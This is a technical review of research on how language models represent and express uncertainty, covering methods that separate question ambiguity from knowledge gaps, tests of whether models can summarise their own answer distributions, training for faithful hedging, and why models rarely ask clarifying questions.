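The left side is the entropy of the pooled answers to all versions of the question, grouped by meaning. The last term is the average entropy of the answers to a single version. The mutual information in the middle measures how much the answers differ from version to version. It works like the ensemble score, but with several versions of the question instead of several models.

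The table applies the formula to two simple cases, each with two equally weighted versions.

| Question | Answers to version 1 | Answers to version 2 | Total | Between versions | Within versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snake, both casts known | Holloway 100% | Johansson 100% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Birthday, not known | Date A 50%, date B 50% | Date A 50%, date B 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

For the snake, pooling gives two answers with probability 0.5 each, so the total entropy is ln 2. Each version alone has a certain answer, so all of the entropy comes from disagreement between the versions. For the birthday, rewording changes nothing, so all of the entropy is within the versions. The imaginary model that sometimes gives a wrong third name has both problems. Of its 0.943 nats, 0.618 come from differences between the versions and 0.325 from uncertainty within them.

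Hou and colleagues tested whether the disagreement term could identify the ambiguous questions among 200 sampled from AmbigQA. GPT-4 wrote the clarified versions and GPT-3.5 answered them. The AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. It rose to 0.90 with the dataset's own clarified versions, which suggests that GPT-4 often missed a possible reading. However, the 0.90 overstates the method's performance because annotators wrote those versions after finding that the answers differed.

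The disagreement term should in theory be zero for clear questions, but it averaged 0.28 for them and 0.67 for ambiguous ones. A model that is guessing may guess differently when the wording changes, and small samples differ by chance, so a knowledge gap can raise the term that is meant to measure ambiguity. Some of AmbigQA's labels are also doubtful. Tang and colleagues point to "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", which the dataset treats as ambiguous because one of its versions asks about the first woman, even though that is a different question rather than a reading of the original.

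The other term, the entropy within versions, is harder to interpret. Hou and colleagues warn that it differs from the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, and they treat it as epistemic only if ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. A request for any film with a talking snake breaks this assumption, because the entropy can be high even though the model isn't missing any knowledge.

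In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that separates all three cases. It has 539 sets of three questions. In each set, one question has a single answer, one has several correct answers and asks for any of them ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one lacks a detail that the user would have to supply. They tested scores that give one number per question, not decompositions like the one above, and no score was consistently best. Scores based on agreement between samples performed poorly when several answers were correct.

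### Similar answers and unclear phrases

Grouping by meaning treats two answers as either the same or different, so "1998" and "1 October 1998" can count as different dates. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) still separates uncertainty between versions from uncertainty within them, but replaces the groups with similarity scores. It puts the scores in a matrix with a row and column for each answer, divides the matrix by the number of answers, and takes the entropy of its eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Unrelated answers (s = 0) give 0.69 nats, the same as two separate groups, and identical answers (s = 1) give zero. If the two dates have a similarity of 0.8, they give 0.33 nats.

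This method, called Spectral Uncertainty, had an AUROC of 0.69 when Microsoft's Phi-4 answered AmbigQA questions, compared with 0.63 for the original. With Llama 4 Maverick, it had 0.604 against 0.595, a difference too small to be good evidence of an improvement on 200 questions.

Neither method identifies the words that need clarifying. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) addresses this. One of its examples is the sentence "The man in the suit walked into the bank", with the question of whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could be a financial bank or a riverbank. If the four combinations are equally likely and the answer is yes only for a customer at a financial bank, the probability of yes is 1/4 and the disagreement between versions is 0.56 nats.

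Clarifying either phrase first removes 0.22 nats on average, and clarifying the other then removes the rest, so a phrase's contribution depends on the order. Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff, average each phrase's contribution over all possible orders. Each phrase here gets 0.28 nats, and in general the shares add up to the total.

The method's AUROC was 0.66 on AmbigQA and 0.78 on AmbiEnt, compared with 0.61 and 0.55 for Hou and colleagues' method. With GPT-5.4-mini answering the AmbigQA questions, the advantage disappeared (0.636 against 0.646). The method's clearer benefit is showing the user what to fix. In a simulated medical interview, it flagged a patient's description of phlegm as "pretty dark", and the doctor next asked whether the phlegm contained blood.

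### From an answer to a question and back

Hou and colleagues start from the possible readings of a question and collect answers to them. CircleClar, a method from Tang and colleagues, works in the opposite direction, from answers to readings. It estimates model ambiguity (the correct answers that a particular model can supply) rather than world ambiguity.

Tang and colleagues set three conditions on clarified questions to connect answers with readings. A clarified question must have exactly one answer. That answer must also be correct for the original question, which rules out "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" Two clarified questions with the same answer count as the same clarification, whatever their wording. If every correct answer has at least one clarified question, each answer matches exactly one group of clarified questions, so a method can use either to find the other.

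Defining a reading by its answer has odd consequences. Sterling Holloway was also the original voice of Disney's Winnie the Pooh, so a question about Pooh would count as a clarification of the question about the snake. Tang and colleagues accept that unrelated questions can qualify in theory, but say this doesn't happen in practice because the model is given the original question when it writes each clarification. The third condition matters more. If one actor had voiced the snake in both films, the two readings would count as one and nothing would prompt the model to ask which film the user meant. That is fine for this question, but the choice of film would still be unresolved if the user next asked about the film's bear.

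CircleClar prompts the model six times to list every plausible answer and merges the lists. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, without giving the answer away. The model then answers each clarified question ten times. An answer survives if it is the most common reply and makes up at least 60% of the ten. Here is how this might go for two imaginary models:

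| Proposed answer | Clarified question | Model that knows both films | Model that knows only the 2016 film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holloway | Who voiced the snake in the 1967 film? | Returns 10 times, kept | Never proposed |
| Johansson | Who voiced the snake in the 2016 film? | Returns 9 times, kept | Returns 10 times, kept |
| A wrong third name | Who voiced the snake in the radio version? | Returns twice, dropped | Returns 3 times, dropped |

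Tang and colleagues' rule depends on how many answers remain, so the first model should ask which film the user means and the second should answer "Scarlett Johansson". The rule does not account for how likely each reading is, so the first model would ask even if nearly everyone meant the 2016 film, and asking has drawbacks too.

The third name fails because the model had to invent a version of the story to fit it, and can't reliably reproduce the name from that version. But Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong name would pass if the model gave it every time.

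### How well the round trip works

Checking CircleClar requires knowing which answers each model really has. Tang and colleagues gave each model the dataset's own clarified questions and counted an answer as available if at least 90% of ten replies matched it. This test is a stricter version of CircleClar's own last step, so the check may favour the method.

They then scored each estimated set by its F1, which combines precision (the share of the estimated answers that belong in the set) and recall (the share of the set that the method found):

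F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the answers available to a model are Holloway and Johansson, and the method returns both plus a wrong third name, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. The table gives the average F1 on 100 ambiguous questions whose annotations Tang and colleagues checked and corrected.

| Method | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CircleClar | 0.741 | 0.689 |
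| Hou and colleagues' method, adapted | 0.639 | 0.779 |
| One list of all plausible answers | 0.594 | 0.685 |
| 50 single answers | 0.555 | 0.618 |

CircleClar had the best F1 in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The datasets also included the original AmbigQA and a set of database requests. CircleClar's loss to Hou and colleagues' method on GPT-5.5 is hard to interpret because Tang and colleagues chose that method's cut-off separately for each model and dataset to maximise its F1, but used a 60% cut-off for CircleClar throughout.

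For GPT-5.5, CircleClar raised F1 by only 0.004 over asking once for a list, though with three proposed answers it needs 39 calls to the model (six lists, three clarified questions and 30 answers). The single list's F1 rose steadily with model size, from 0.234 for Qwen3-4B to 0.414 for Qwen3-30B and then to the two GPT scores in the table. Smaller models list many answers that don't belong. Only 40% of the answers Qwen3-30B listed belonged, compared with 73% of those that remained after CircleClar. The round trip mainly removes wrong answers, so it helps less when a model proposes fewer of them.

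Tang and colleagues also tested whether the number of surviving answers could detect questions that are ambiguous for a particular model, meaning the model has at least two answers available. CircleClar was the best detector overall. Most earlier detectors performed close to chance, but they had a different target. If a model knows only the 2016 film, flagging the snake question counts as an error in this test, even though the question is ambiguous.

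CircleClar also performed best in most settings when the task was to choose between asking, answering and abstaining. Putting the rule in the prompt gave little consistent improvement over a general instruction to ask when a question is unclear. Yet a model can choose the right action for the wrong reason. For example, if its surviving answers are Holloway and a wrong name, it will correctly ask the user to clarify, but it may offer a choice between a real film and one that doesn't exist.

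### Showing a model its own samples

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach, called belief-augmented generation, in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* They sample ten replies to a question and put them into a new prompt for the same model. They tell it to ask the user for clarification if the replies address different readings of the question, abstain if they contradict each other on the facts, and answer if they largely agree. Without such instructions, the six models they tested asked for clarification or abstained on only about 3% of questions.

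In the tests, another model played a user who had one reading of the question in mind and answered any clarifying questions. The best prompt for each model, combined with a second round of sampling before the final reply, raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points. That figure excludes questions on which a model abstained, and abstaining accounted for most of the gain for the Qwen models.

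The models were much worse at telling when to ask. Of the questions on which they chose to ask the user, 55% to 64% were ambiguous, depending on the model. Choosing at random would have given about 58.5%, the share of all the questions that were ambiguous. When Gemini 2.5 Flash's prompt contained only the instructions, 77% of the questions it chose were ambiguous, compared with 64% when the prompt also contained its ten sampled replies.

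The samples may have misled the model because different answers can look like different interpretations of the question. When replies named different actors for the same character, models sometimes invented film adaptations to explain the difference. A clarifying question based on these makes the user choose between films that don't exist. The questions were more useful when the replies included context, such as "the FIFA World Cup" in one and "the rugby World Cup" in another. Prompts for short answers often removed this context, so a system that samples only names to save money may lose the evidence it needs.

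Asking a clarifying question also helps only if the model can use the user's answer. Baan and colleagues measured this by putting the intended reading into the question from the start. Gemini's accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7%, but Qwen3-8B's rose only from 33.1% to 33.7%. For the smaller model, missing facts were a much bigger problem than unclear questions. Tang and colleagues' rule accounts for this by counting only the readings a model can answer.

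### A model that knows only one film

The same feature is the rule's weak point, because a model that has information about only the 2016 film has one surviving answer and outputs "Scarlett Johansson" without signaling that there is another film. If 5/9 of users mean the 1967 film, those users get the wrong actor with no sign of uncertainty.

Tang and colleagues reason that such a model has no alternative to act on. Although it can't offer the user a choice of two actors, it can state which reading it has answered. "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" adds four words and lets someone who has just watched the older film notice the mismatch. The rule treats this reply and the bare name as the same action, although only the longer one signals which film the model assumed.

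A model may name the wrong actor even when the user specifies the film. Baan and colleagues added the intended reading to each question, then scored the replies against that reading alone and against any reading of the original question. The second score was about five to seven points higher for every model, so some replies matched a reading that the clarified question had ruled out. The researchers suggest that models may favour one salient reading so strongly that they ignore the clarification, perhaps because they lack the facts needed to answer under the other readings.

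CircleClar also drops the 1967 reading if the model has learned of the film but not its cast. Hou and colleagues' method can keep that reading because it starts from the readings. Suppose the model always names Johansson for the 2016 version and spreads its answers evenly over three other names for the 1967 version. Disagreement between the versions accounts for 0.69 of the 1.24 nats of total entropy, and uncertainty within the 1967 version accounts for the other 0.55. The question is therefore ambiguous, and the model also lacks a fact needed to answer one reading. The best reply combines two of the rule's actions by naming Johansson for the 2016 film and admitting that the model can't identify who voiced the snake in 1967.

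A model with no information about the 1967 film can't write that version of the question, so it has to come from outside, for example from a web search or a second model. Hou and colleagues' method allows for this, since the model that writes the clarified versions doesn't have to be the one that answers them.

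## Whether a model can describe its own range of answers

Baan and colleagues gave models ten of their own replies to help them choose between answering, asking and abstaining. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can describe its answer distribution without seeing any sampled answers. They assume that one sentence can describe a whole distribution, and illustrate this with an imaginary model that usually answers "What is the main city of France?" with Paris, but sometimes with Toulouse or Marseille.

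| Kind of reply | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | "The capital of France is Paris." |
| Answer with a number | The same sentence, marked "75%" |
| Answer with a hedge | "I'm very sure that the capital of France is Paris." |
| Summary of the distribution | It is 75% sure of Paris, the capital and commercial hub, but the answer could also be Toulouse or Marseille |

The number and the hedge only describe how sure the model is of Paris, while the summary also names the other cities.

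### A test with hidden words

To score a summary, Kirchhof and colleagues use a fill-in-the-blank exercise:

1. They sample 50 answers to the question from the model.
2. They sample one more answer and hide a word in it.
3. A judge model predicts the hidden word from the summary.
4. The same judge predicts it again, this time from the 50 answers.
5. They measure how much probability would have to move to turn one prediction into the other. This is called the 1-Wasserstein distance.

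In one example, the question is who the first Australian prime minister was, and the judge predicts the hidden word in "Edmund _ was elected in 1901". The judge gives "Barton" a probability of 0.70 and "Deakin" 0.28 when it uses the summary, and 0.78 and 0.18 when it uses the samples. The distance is the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two predictions match, here about 0.10. The final score averages these distances over many hidden words, answers and questions, and lower is better.

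A perfect summary scores zero because it contains the same information about the model's answers as the samples do, so the judge makes the same prediction for any hidden word from either one. Kirchhof and colleagues also prove the reverse under mild conditions. If the predictions match for every hidden word in every possible answer, the summary is as useful as the samples for predicting the model's next answer.

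Suppose the model's answers are 75% Paris, 15% Toulouse and 10% Marseille, and the hidden word is the last one in "Its main city is Paris". An idealised judge that splits the probability evenly when it has no weights would give these distances:

| What the judge sees | Paris | Toulouse | Marseille | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The samples | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – |
| "Paris" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
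| "Paris, Toulouse or Marseille" | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| "75% Paris, otherwise Toulouse or Marseille" | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| All three cities with the right percentages | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 |

The unweighted list names every city but does worse than "Paris" alone because it makes two unlikely answers look as probable as the likely one.

To validate the score, Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write good summaries of sampled answers, and bad ones with key facts changed. The score ranked the good summary above the bad one in 98.8% of cases, and above an accurate summary that left out some answers or details in 93.2%. A language model that rated how well each summary matched the samples did about as well against the bad summaries (98.3%), but ranked the good summary above the incomplete ones in only 47.3% of cases. The score also agreed with the majority of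 five human raters almost as well as the raters agreed with each other.

A summary that pasted in all 50 answers would probably score very well, so Kirchhof and colleagues recommend reporting the summary's length alongside its score.

### Asking for a summary and sampling first

They tested 20 models on trivia and other factual questions. The baseline was a single greedy answer with no mention of alternatives. The table shows scores, multiplied by 1,000, for four of the models.

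| Model | Greedy answer | Asked for a summary | Asked to reason, then summarise | Given 20 samples to summarise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | – | 105 | 90 |

When models had to summarise their range of answers directly, without first seeing samples, most did worse than the greedy answer, and the few improvements were tiny. None of the four reasoning models beat the greedy answer. Summarising samples worked for nearly all the models, and ten samples were almost as good as twenty. The scale has no natural unit, so differences that look small may still matter. For comparison, people who summarised samples from Qwen2.5 72B scored 90, while the model itself scored 88 on the same questions.

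The greedy answer is a strong baseline because models often have only one answer. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer every time on 71% of the questions, and for those no summary can do better. When asked to summarise their answers, models tended to add alternatives anyway. Qwen2.5 72B listed several answers on 67% of the questions where its samples agreed and on 85% of those where they differed. Given that gap, Kirchhof and colleagues' description of the summaries as nearly independent of the distribution is slightly too strong, but a user could learn little from a list about whether the model's samples differed.

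This supports the worry in *Position* that a model's stated alternatives may come from its training data rather than its own distribution. On one dataset, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning included the correct answer, compared with 71.3% of greedy answers, even though the summaries poorly described what the model would otherwise have answered.

### Why sampling makes the difference

Information about alternatives can therefore be recovered from a model's behaviour, but these models couldn't reliably use it while writing a single reply. One likely reason is that the chance of answering "Toulouse" is spread over many possible wordings rather than stored as a number the model can copy into a sentence. Sampling adds up those wordings by running the model repeatedly. The answers then become part of the text the model reads, much as a scratchpad made "penguin" available in the guessing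 game. Asking for all the possible answers also changes the prompt, so the model continues a different kind of text, one that lists possibilities.

Models can accurately describe a distribution that their own samples don't follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gave models five tasks with a target distribution. When the models listed examples or probabilities, they misplaced 0.03 of the probability on average. When they produced one sample at a time, they misplaced 0.52. SelfReflect shows that models struggle to describe the distribution they do follow, but this isn't because they can't put a distribution into words.

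Kirchhof and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 summaries made from sampled answers. Its score improved on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests that it memorised the summaries. One attempt on one small model doesn't prove that models can't learn to describe their range of answers. If Nakkiran and colleagues' account of calibration is right, some of the information needed to do so should already be inside the network.

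Summarising 20 samples took 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for a greedy answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) edits hedges into finished replies, and the most robust confidence measure it evaluated is also slower because it needs repeated sampling.

### Whether hedging words match the samples

A hedge such as "probably" is a more modest signal than a summary, since it covers only the answer the model gives. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, defined how faithful such a hedge is:

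faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would give the claim based only on its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 other sampled answers that don't contradict it. If half the samples contradict "Sterling Holloway", giving that answer without a hedge has a decisiveness of about 1 and a confidence of 0.5, so its faithfulness is 0.5. "It's possible that it was Sterling Holloway" would have a faithfulness close to 1.

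Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging faithfulness over ten equally weighted levels of confidence. A model that always sounds certain or hedges at random scores about 0.5. Without special instructions, five GPT and Gemini models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. Prompts that asked for hedging raised the best score to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6. With these prompts, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones as fact.

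Those models are old, and the measure assumes that "possibly" means the same in a model's answer as it does to a human reader. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoided that assumption by calculating the average confidence behind each hedge for 13 models and checking whether it stayed the same on new questions and other datasets. GPT-5's averages changed by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's changed less, by 0.08 and 0.12, but its different hedges all stood for similar levels of confidence. Even a user who knew the average confidence behind each of a model's hedges would learn little from them.

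### Prompting and training for faithful hedges

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, wrote prompts that tell a model to reflect on its confidence before answering. The prompts improved faithfulness by up to 61%. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead sampled ten answers to each question, added a hedge to each based on how many of the others agreed with it, and fine-tuned the model on the results. An answer with a confidence of 0.5 got "possible", and one above 0.9 got "certain". The faithfulness of a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on the dataset used for training, and to about the same level on two others. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

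The newest method is reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. The model writes a confidence score after each sentence, and training rewards scores that match the consistency of its samples. Training also gives good replies extra weight if the model predicted how faithful its scores would be. A second model then turns the scores into hedges. The table gives average faithfulness over ten datasets, calculated with a revised formula. The last two rows give the faithfulness of the numerical scores before the second model rewrites them.

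| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Prompts from MetaFaith | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged samples | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Much larger models did worse even with the MetaFaith prompts. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

Training models to hedge has worked, but training them to summarize their range of answers failed. To hedge, a model needs only one number about the answer it is already giving, whereas a summary also requires the other answers and their weights. Even a faithful hedge can tell the user little. For example, Eikema and colleagues' model replied, "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." The user learns that Elsley is a doubtful answer, but not who is more likely.

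A trained model may also produce good hedges without using its own distribution over answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, warn that it could learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes a related problem in tests of self-knowledge. Different models tend to agree with the same statements, so a model can predict much of its own behaviour by describing a typical language model. A shortcut that works is still useful to the user, but it will fail on questions where this model differs from the typical one.

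The scores also depend on how researchers measure confidence. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored the same reasoning text from a DeepSeek model in three ways. The text scored 0.78 for faithfulness when they estimated confidence from token probabilities, and 0.66 when they estimated it from repeated samples. Training models to reason didn't by itself make their hedges more faithful. Prompts that had helped other models mostly failed on reasoning models.

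### Whether a faithful report helps the user

Faithfulness differs from calibration, which compares stated confidence with how often the answers are right. Suppose a model gives the same birthday in nine out of ten samples, but answers this consistent are right only 60% of the time. Saying "I'm 90% sure" would be faithful but misleading, while "I'm 60% sure" would be accurate but have a faithfulness of only 0.7. Methods for improving calibration can therefore make hedges less faithful, as Liu, Yona and colleagues found.

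Yona and colleagues argue that faithfulness is the more achievable goal, because a model needs only to report its own state, not work out whether that state matches the world. A confident reply then means that the model would probably give the same answer again. They call the errors that remain "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. They also argue that hedging is better than refusing to answer. In their simulation of a typical confidence score, withholding enough doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct ones. With hedging, the user would still get those answers.

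This is a good argument for hedging, but it works best when the distribution is reasonably calibrated. Someone who asks for a birthday wants to know whether the date is right, and will read "90% sure" that way, not as how often the model would repeat the date. Since post-training often makes models overconfident, a faithful report of the distribution can pass that overconfidence on to the user. When a model gives a single percentage, accuracy should matter more than faithfulness.

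A list of alternatives can help even when its probabilities are wrong. If a model gives Holloway for the 1967 film at 90% and Johansson for the 2016 film at 10%, the user can pick the film they meant and ignore the percentages. A user who gets three possible birthdays can't pick the right one, and learns only that the model is guessing.

Faithfulness also doesn't require the model to explain why its answers differ. If the samples contain only the actors' names, SelfReflect gives little or no credit for adding the films, because the hidden words never include them. The summary "50% Sterling Holloway, 40% Scarlett Johansson, 10% somebody else" can then get a perfect score, even though it reads as if the model were unsure about the cast of one film. Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is therefore not enough, and that the wording should depend on the source of the uncertainty,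 such as "It depends on what you meant" for an ambiguous request and "I do not recall" for a knowledge gap.

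## Models that recognise ambiguity but answer anyway

To signal that a question is ambiguous, a model has to recognise the ambiguity and then mention it instead of answering. Jinyan Su and Claire Cardie measured these two steps separately in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models (six from OpenAI, two Claude and two Qwen) 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 of which are labelled ambiguous. AmbigQA also includes 2,460 rewritten versions of the ambiguous questions, each with a single reading.

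Su and Cardie tested the models in two settings, each with and without Wikipedia passages about the question. In the first, the models answered the questions. In the second, they judged whether each question was ambiguous, explained why, and listed the interpretations. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then read the replies from the first setting and classified each as an answer, a refusal or a request for clarification.

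Without the passages, eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge ambiguity. But when given the questions without that instruction, most of them answered more than 95%. They asked for clarification on 0.2% to 4.9% of the ambiguous questions, an average of 1.2% across the models. With the passages, the average fell to 0.4%.

### How much the models recognise

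Recognition rates alone can't support the "knowing" in the title, because they mean little without the accuracy on clear questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of the recognition rate and the accuracy on clear questions, so calling everything ambiguous scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. The table shows balanced accuracy for six of the models, without the passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged clear | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
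|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 62% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 55% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 54% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 51% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The ten models averaged 56%, so most of them were only a little better than chance. GPT-4o had the highest recognition rate, but it labelled about 725 of the 1,000 questions ambiguous, and only 64% of those were actually ambiguous, compared with 57.5% of the whole sample. If GPT-4o had asked the user for clarification whenever it judged a question ambiguous, it would also have done so for 62% of the clear questions. It labelled 65% of the rewritten versions ambiguous too, although those already contain the missing detail.

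Some of these apparent mistakes may be defensible. The prompt defined ambiguity broadly, counting any question that could refer to different "contexts", and Tang and colleagues pointed out that some of AmbigQA's labels are doubtful. A model that correctly flags an ambiguity the annotators missed is marked wrong. Still, the figures support a weaker claim than the title. These models carried some information about which questions were ambiguous, but not enough to decide reliably when to ask.

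Balanced accuracy also suggests that the Wikipedia passages helped models slightly in telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. With the passages, it rose for nine of the ten models, and the average went from 56% to 60%. Average accuracy on the clear questions rose by 11 points, while average recognition of the ambiguous ones fell by 3. Su and Cardie think the passages act mainly as a cue that a question can be answered, which pushes models towards the label "unambiguous". That fits GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose by 26 points on the clear questions and fell by 18 on the ambiguous ones. But if the passages only pushed models towards that label, the average loss on ambiguous questions should have been about as large as the gain on clear ones.

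The models also differed from human annotators in the kinds of ambiguity they identified. They more often attributed ambiguity to a shared name and, to a lesser extent, to a work existing in several versions, like the *Jungle Book* films. They much less often cited unclear scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", which could call for a continent, a front or a single battle.

### What counts as answering anyway

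GPT-5 nano's categories leave out two ways of signalling ambiguity. A reply that names both actors with their films contains an answer and no question, so it would count as a pure answer, as would "Scarlett Johansson" alone. "Scarlett Johansson, in the 2016 film" would probably count as one too. The rates of direct answers therefore show that the models rarely asked for clarification, but not how often they chose one reading without signalling the ambiguity.

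The labels are also somewhat inconsistent. GPT-5 nano labelled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies to ambiguous questions as containing an answer, none as refusing and 0.3% as asking a question. At least 99.2% should therefore be pure answers, but it gave that label to only 91.7%. This gap of more than seven points is larger than any clarification rate in the study. It barely weakens the finding that questions were rare, but it means that comparing a model that asked 0.3% of the time with one that asked 0.7% is of little use.

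Claude 3.5 Haiku asked clarifying questions most often, but both it and Qwen2.5 14B asked them at least as often when the original question was clear as when it was ambiguous. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked noticeably more often about ambiguous questions, though 2.3% of 575 is about 13 questions.

The set-up may also have discouraged clarifying questions. The paper describes the models in the first setting as "asked to answer it directly", and a model following that instruction has a good reason not to reply with a question. Users don't normally tell a chatbot to answer directly, though a bare trivia question arguably implies it.

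Even a perfect clarifying question wouldn't always have led to a correct answer. GPT-4.1 answered 55.0% of the rewritten questions correctly, and it got every rewritten version right for only 21.4% of the ambiguous questions. On the ambiguous originals, 53.2% of its answers matched the answer key, but the key includes answers to several readings, so a user with one reading in mind would have got a suitable answer less often than that. Asking those users what they meant would have helped, but only where the model could answer the clarified question correctly.

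### Older tests and newer models

The ten models were old by May 2026. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 date from 2022 and 2023, and none of the ten is a reasoning model. It is also unclear which Claude models were tested, because the text lists versions 3.5 while an appendix table lists the identifiers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark of about 12,000 items covering several types of ambiguity, found that the models of the time were poor at identifying ambiguous requests. Telling them to reason step by step or showing them a few examples helped only slightly and could make them overconfident. They also often asked bad clarifying questions, partly because they used their knowledge inaccurately. This suggests that the models lacked the skill to handle ambiguity as well as the tendency to ask about it, which fits the balanced accuracies better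 than the view that models recognise ambiguity but don't mention it.

Baan and colleagues provide the best comparison for somewhat newer models. Without special instructions, the six models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked for clarification or abstained on only about 3% of questions. So models newer than those Su and Cardie tested still usually answered directly. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may well recognise ambiguity better but wouldn't necessarily ask more often, since that also depends on what their training rewards.

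### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues blame the right-or-wrong marking of most benchmarks, under which a guess with even a small chance of being right beats "I don't know". They compare this to an exam on which students lose nothing by guessing. Such marking gives developers who want their models to rank highly a reason to train them to guess.

Their remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and to state the deduction in the instructions. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t, the deduction is t/(1 − t), and the expected score for answering is

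p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

where p is the chance of being right. This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

The argument is about knowledge gaps, and ambiguous questions complicate it. Suppose 5/9 of the people who ask about the snake mean the 1967 film, and the model names the right actor whenever it is told which film they mean. The table gives the model's average score under three marking schemes.

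| Reply | Key accepts either actor | Key accepts only the actor the user meant | Same key, three points off for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway" | 1 | 0.56 | −0.78 |
| "Which film do you mean?", and the test ends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Which film do you mean?", and the test supplies the film | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An answer key that accepts either actor gives the model the least reason to ask for clarification. The model gets full marks for ignoring the ambiguity, and deductions for wrong answers never apply. If the key accepts only the intended actor, the deduction makes guessing a poor choice, but asking still earns no more than "I don't know". Asking earns more only if the test includes a second turn in which someone answers the model's question.

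Kalai and colleagues support their argument with this kind of calculation and a survey of benchmarks. They didn't train the same model under two marking schemes and compare how often it guessed. The incentive is real, but it's still unclear how much of the behaviour it explains.

### Raters who see one reply

Su and Cardie suggest a different source for the habit, the human ratings used in post-training. Models learn to produce what raters find helpful, so if raters don't reward replies that mention ambiguity, the models learn to leave it out.

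Suppose a rater compares "Scarlett Johansson" with "Which film do you mean?" as replies to the question about the snake. The rater didn't write the question, so they have no particular film in mind. A quick search confirms that Johansson voiced the snake, which makes the first reply correct and complete. The second reply helps only one turn later, when the user names the film and gets the right actor, and the rater never sees that turn. To prefer the clarifying question, the rater would have to think of both films and imagine how the conversation might continue.

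Training on thousands of such choices would lower the reward for clarifying questions in general, including good ones, and so make them rarer.

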